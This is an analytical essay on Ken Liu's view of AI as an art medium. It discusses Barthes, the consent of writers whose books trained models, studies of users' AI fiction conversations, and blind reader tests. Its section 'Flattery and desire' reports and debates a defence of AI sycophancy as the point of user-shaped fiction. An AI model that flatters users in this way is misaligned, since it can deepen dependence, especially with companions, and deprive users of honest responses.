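Liu's comparison of language models to Roland Barthes's modern writer draws on Barthes's 1967 essay "The Death of the Author". Barthes called this writer a "scriptor", in contrast to an author who creates a work out of her own inner life. On this view, a text is a fabric of quotations. The reader puts its meaning together, and the writer's intentions have no special authority over it.

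The parallel fits the translation experiment well. ChatGPT had no experience of exile or demotion to express. It rearranged existing language, and whatever meaning the stoic version had arose when Liu read it. Barthes also helps explain why Liu can value the output without believing that anybody is speaking.

But Barthes gives little support to the claim that a model captures the consciousnesses behind its training texts, since he argued that readers should stop looking for a consciousness behind a text. He doesn't help with the egolet either, because if the author's private intentions don't matter, neither do the ten things she decided not to say. Liu's complaint that the imitations sound nothing like him assumes that there is a particular person to get right. He seems to want Barthes for the composite and a much more traditional view of the author for the individual. That position is defensible,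 because a culture's stock of phrases is different from a person's way of choosing among them, but Barthes supports only the part about the composite.

### The writers who were not asked

If training captures people's points of view, those people may object. The programme entry for the March 2026 panel, AWP's *Art Under Threat*, describes chatbots as trained on millions of books "without authors' consent" and calls this theft. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, told NPR that writers are free to train a model on their own work, but that output containing other people's work requires permission. Liu avoided this problem with robo_ken, but not in the Chen Zi'ang experiment, which needed a model trained on nearly everything. In his interview with Lee, he called copyright a critical policy issue and listed the ethics of training data among the questions still under debate, but he advised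 against pushing for consensus or making policy before people understand the models better. At the panel he asked the audience to judge the technology apart from the companies that sell it. His own theory makes that difficult, because if the noematograph is valuable for the subjectivities in it, its value comes from the writers. Delaying a decision on what they are owed would then mainly benefit the companies that already have their books.

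## Art made by taking part, and why the results are often dull

Liu sees signs of the new medium in what people already do with AI for fun. His examples include a woman who writes a story with an AI boyfriend, and the "make it more" chain, in which someone asks for a picture and then repeatedly tells the model to make it more cosy, say, or more sinister, until it is absurd. He also mentions chatbots that play fictional characters and an online community that made a picture story about heists of the *Mona Lisa*.

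Liu thinks people find all of these absorbing to make, but the results bore everyone else. He repeated the point in 2026 on ChinaTalk, where he called it "an intense personalization effect". An essay on Literary Hub describes a similar gap in computer-generated writing. Readers don't share the experience of making it and see only the words, which the essay describes as "little more than aftereffects".

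Liu concludes that AI art will be personal and short-lived, more like a board game or a shared meal than a novel. He calls the people who will make and enjoy it "creasumers", a blend of "creator" and "consumer". The board game comparison makes the dullness of the results seem less damning, because people don't think less of a game when a written record of it would bore almost anyone who wasn't there.

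Still, chess, video games and recordings of other people's role-playing sessions all have large audiences. Taking part can produce something worth watching if the players are skilled or funny enough, so the pattern Liu describes may partly reflect how new everyone is to the medium.

### What people do with a story machine

Making fiction with AI absorbs some people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had chatted through a free website and agreed that researchers could publish what they wrote. The team used a language model to sort the conversations, after checking its labels against their own on a sample of 300. About 34% of the conversations asked for fiction, broadly defined to include role-play and "what if" questions. Around half of these fiction conversations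 were fanfiction, which borrows characters from existing books, games and shows, and more than a quarter were sexually explicit.

Among the users who asked for fiction, 2% had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user lowered fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%. The users were also probably not typical, since the site required no account and may have attracted people who wanted to see what they could get the model to write.

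The heaviest user started nearly the same scene from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times over several months. In most versions, a schoolgirl unexpectedly goes into labour. The user often stopped partway through a line of dialogue and let the model finish the story. Another user had more than 900 conversations in eleven months, including more than 30 about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her mother's forced marriage. A 182-word prompt for one of these specified the school's name and the purchase of a scarf, which is magical in some versions, but left the dialogue to the model.

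Ted Chiang argues that a prompt contains too few choices to make art, and his argument applies to these stories because the model wrote nearly all the sentences. Gupta and colleagues reply that readers of some genres may care only about the large choices, such as who the characters are and who falls in love with whom. Fanfiction sites already let readers search by such choices, through tags for characters, relationships and plots. A user who keeps the prompt fixed and asks for another version enjoys the variety in the small choices without wanting to make them.

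These people look much like Liu's creasumers. Gupta and colleagues call such a person a "solipsistic reader-writer", someone who directs and reads a story with no other person involved. The researchers say they don't know who the users were or whether they shared their stories. Some may have been preparing a game for friends. The conversations therefore support Liu's claim that making these things is absorbing, but they can't show whether the results bored anyone else.

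Liu's examples involve quite different numbers of people. The *Mona Lisa* story needed a community, and in the podcast that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Liu praises people who post results from their own versions of a prompt until a large group is playing together. This needn't contradict his claim that other people's results are boring, because players may enjoy each other's results in a way that outsiders don't. The AI boyfriend, however, has only one human player, so the comparison to a shared meal doesn't fully fit that story.

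The commercial products that Gupta and colleagues mention are mostly closer to the boyfriend. More than 20 million people a month use Character.AI, where they design characters and chat with them, and Google's Gemini Storybook turns a prompt into a ten-page illustrated book. Gupta and colleagues also mention a film by Gary Hustwit that unfolds differently at each showing, though viewers can still watch it without taking part.

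### Three reasons that may not last

Liu gives three explanations for the dullness. The models are still weak, and the companies that run them restrict what they may produce. The models also have what he calls null subjectivity, an averaged, inoffensive voice that they use unless somebody asks them to take a stance. The novelist Vauhini Vara has described ChatGPT's voice similarly, as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat".

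These explanations don't fit well with Liu's conclusion that AI art will stay personal, like a meal. Developers can improve a weak model, users can ask for a stronger voice, and companies can relax their rules. If these are the causes, the dullness is temporary, and AI should eventually produce stories that strangers want to read. Liu needs a cause that better models won't remove.

On ChinaTalk, Liu offers another argument for why the results are often dull. Someone might want a film of their favourite novel with their favourite actors. No studio will make it, but an AI could, and Liu thinks only the person who asked for it would find it interesting. On this account, the film bores other people because it fits one person so closely, and a better model would make the fit even closer. This argument is stronger than the three in the essay, though it covers only stories that people make to suit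 themselves.

### Blind tests of AI fiction

When Liu wrote the essay in April 2025, he could find no AI-written novel that had delighted readers. Researchers have since tested shorter pieces on readers who didn't know which ones AI had written.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The models and the writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The 28 writers and 516 other readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers did not judge their own passages.

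At first, the models worked only from a prompt with sample passages and a description of the style. The expert readers chose the human writing for quality roughly three times in four, while the general readers chose the AI passage in 50 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

The team then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 living authors. The experts now preferred the AI passages, choosing them an estimated 58% of the time for quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. The estimates for general readers were 70% and 80%. The extra training also removed many of the clichés that had put the experts off.

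This is good evidence for the idea of null subjectivity, because the same underlying model did much better once a particular writer's voice replaced its default one. It conflicts with two of Liu's other opinions, though. He blamed robo_ken's failure on a shortage of text, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between how much an author had written and how well the imitation did. The cases differ because robo_ken had to learn English from Liu's writing alone, whereas GPT-4o had already been trained on it. Liu also dismissed AI imitations of himself as garbage, but the experts' judgments suggest that a model trained on published work can sound right to skilled readers, at least for a page, although the imitated authors might still have disagreed.

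Ordinary readers may like AI stories even without the extra training. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave 1,498 adults one short story each, written by either a person or an AI. They told half the readers that a person had written the story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who wrote it. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing. In two further experiments, 905 adults read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Readers who considered themselves experts on fiction had no advantage.

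Less formal tests had similar results. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a quiz with eight stories of about 350 words each, some by award-winning writers, and readers again preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. People chose whether to take these quizzes, so the controlled experiments deserve more weight.

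Liu's premise that AI writing bores strangers no longer holds for short prose. Sears and Weisberg's result is especially hard to reconcile with it because their readers took no part in making the stories and still found the AI one more absorbing.

Labeling a story as AI-written may explain part of what Liu noticed. Sears and Weisberg's readers rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants on the same effect. People who are told that ChatGPT wrote a story may therefore find it duller than they otherwise would. Liu expects "the human aura" to keep its appeal, and this preference would be one way it could.

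None of these tests used a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues told the models in detail what should happen in each passage, so the models had to write good sentences but didn't have to come up with a good plot. The models they tested date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the tests are weak evidence of how a whole book would fare now.

Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions another study by Chakrabarty, of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI sold less than those by people. That may reflect the clumsier uses of AI, since the study would have counted a book as human if its AI use was well hidden. Writers have strong reasons to hide it. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors have lost publishing deals, or seen shops withdraw their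 books, after accusations of using AI. If an AI-written novel has delighted readers, its author may well be keeping quiet, so Liu's failure to find one is not strong evidence that nobody could write one.

People might still want to take part in making AI art even if the results weren't dull. People who can afford good restaurants still like to cook, and someone who could read an excellent AI story may still prefer to steer one. But Liu could then no longer argue that AI art will have to be participatory because its products are no good. AI art could just as easily develop in both directions, with finished stories for strangers and private ones for the people who make them.

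### Flattery and desire

Liu also defends AI's sycophancy, which most people consider a fault. "The fact that AI is sycophantic and shapeable by you is the point", he says in the podcast that (Roughly) Daily quotes. He sees an AI as a fiction that the user helps to construct, not as another human being. This is consistent with his treating sycophancy as a hazard in the translation experiment, because a translation must be faithful to the poem, while a game of make-believe only has to please its players.

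The defence is strongest for the *Mona Lisa* heists and weakest for the AI boyfriend. On ChinaTalk, Liu describes AI companions as fiction that people write with an AI "for themselves alone". But someone can know that a companion is fictional and still come to depend on it, especially one that never disagrees or has a bad day. Liu's essay names "easy empathy" as one of the threats from AI but doesn't discuss it, even though flattery matters most with companions.

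Gupta and colleagues are more worried. They describe current models as extremely sycophantic and fear that reading could become a closed loop. They quote the literary scholar Mark McGurl, who thinks people read novels partly to encounter "otherness", the independent mind of an author who won't simply give them what they want. Their figures suggest how narrow the loop can get. Users with at least two fiction conversations repeated or nearly repeated a prompt about 42% of the time, and the ten heaviest users did so 85% of the time. They also quote a Reddit user who felt "extremely addicted" to story generators and had just spent a whole week using them.

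Flattery may not be the cause. The same paper mentions a study of audiobook listeners in which one person played Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* trilogy over and over, for more than five hours a day on average, even though a recording can't adapt to its listener. Some people just love repetition, and that can't be separated in the figures from the effect of a machine that always goes along with them.

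By 2026 Liu was distinguishing this kind of fiction from other art in broader terms. He told ChinaTalk that AI is a "desire-fulfilling machine", whereas artists follow their own dreams and bring back images from what he calls the collective unconscious. He thinks the two are complementary, and that people who enjoy stories made to suit them will still enjoy work by artists who did not set out to please them.

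Many human writers don't fit this picture. In fanfiction and self-published romance, many people write what readers ask for, and Gupta and colleagues see AI fiction as a continuation of both. These are the writers who may find AI a rival. One fanfiction author had published a chapter every two weeks for years while in graduate school. In 2025 the author learned that a devoted reader had been putting each chapter into ChatGPT to generate a version of the next one while waiting. The reader evidently still wanted the real chapter, as Liu would predict, but the author wrote that "it hurt my chest".

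The contrast also leaves the artist's role in the new medium unclear. If AI serves private desires and artists pursue their own visions, the noematograph seems to be for everyone except artists. Liu's novel *All That We See or Seem* suggests a possible role. Julia Z has to find a missing artist who works with AI to help large audiences dream together. The audience takes part, but the artist guides the dream with a vision of their own. None of the examples in Liu's essay includes a person in quite that role.

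### A machine for seeing oneself

Nobody seems to have published a sustained critique of the noematograph. Critics such as Chiang argue against AI art in general, and the fullest response to Liu's term is Nathan Gardels's friendly column in *Noema*.

Gardels finds much the same hope in the philosopher Tobias Rees. Rees imagines an AI with access to all of a person's emails, messages, photos and songs. It could point out patterns in how the person thinks and behaves, discuss whether these are holding the person back, and help to change them. Rees compares this to the ancient practice of working on oneself, which the Greeks called *meletē* and the Romans *meditatio*. Liu speaks of "looking into the strange mirror" and examining one's own subjectivity. Gardels thinks Liu adds a social side, because Liu pictures people playing with AI together.

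The two ideas are less alike than Gardels suggests. Rees wants a view of himself from the outside, including things he may not want to hear. On the podcast, Liu describes a fiction that the user shapes, and he values it for being so easy to shape. A sycophantic AI would suit Rees's purpose poorly, since it would tend to tell people their habits were fine. Talos, the personal AI that Julia uses to criticise her own thinking, is much closer to what Rees has in mind.

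People might still learn something about themselves from a machine that only follows instructions if they reread their requests. The user who invented Meredith Lexington also brought the actor Matthew Broderick into more than 200 conversations, once as the secret father of a character called Paige. Anyone who read that archive would learn something about the user, nearly all of it from the prompts.
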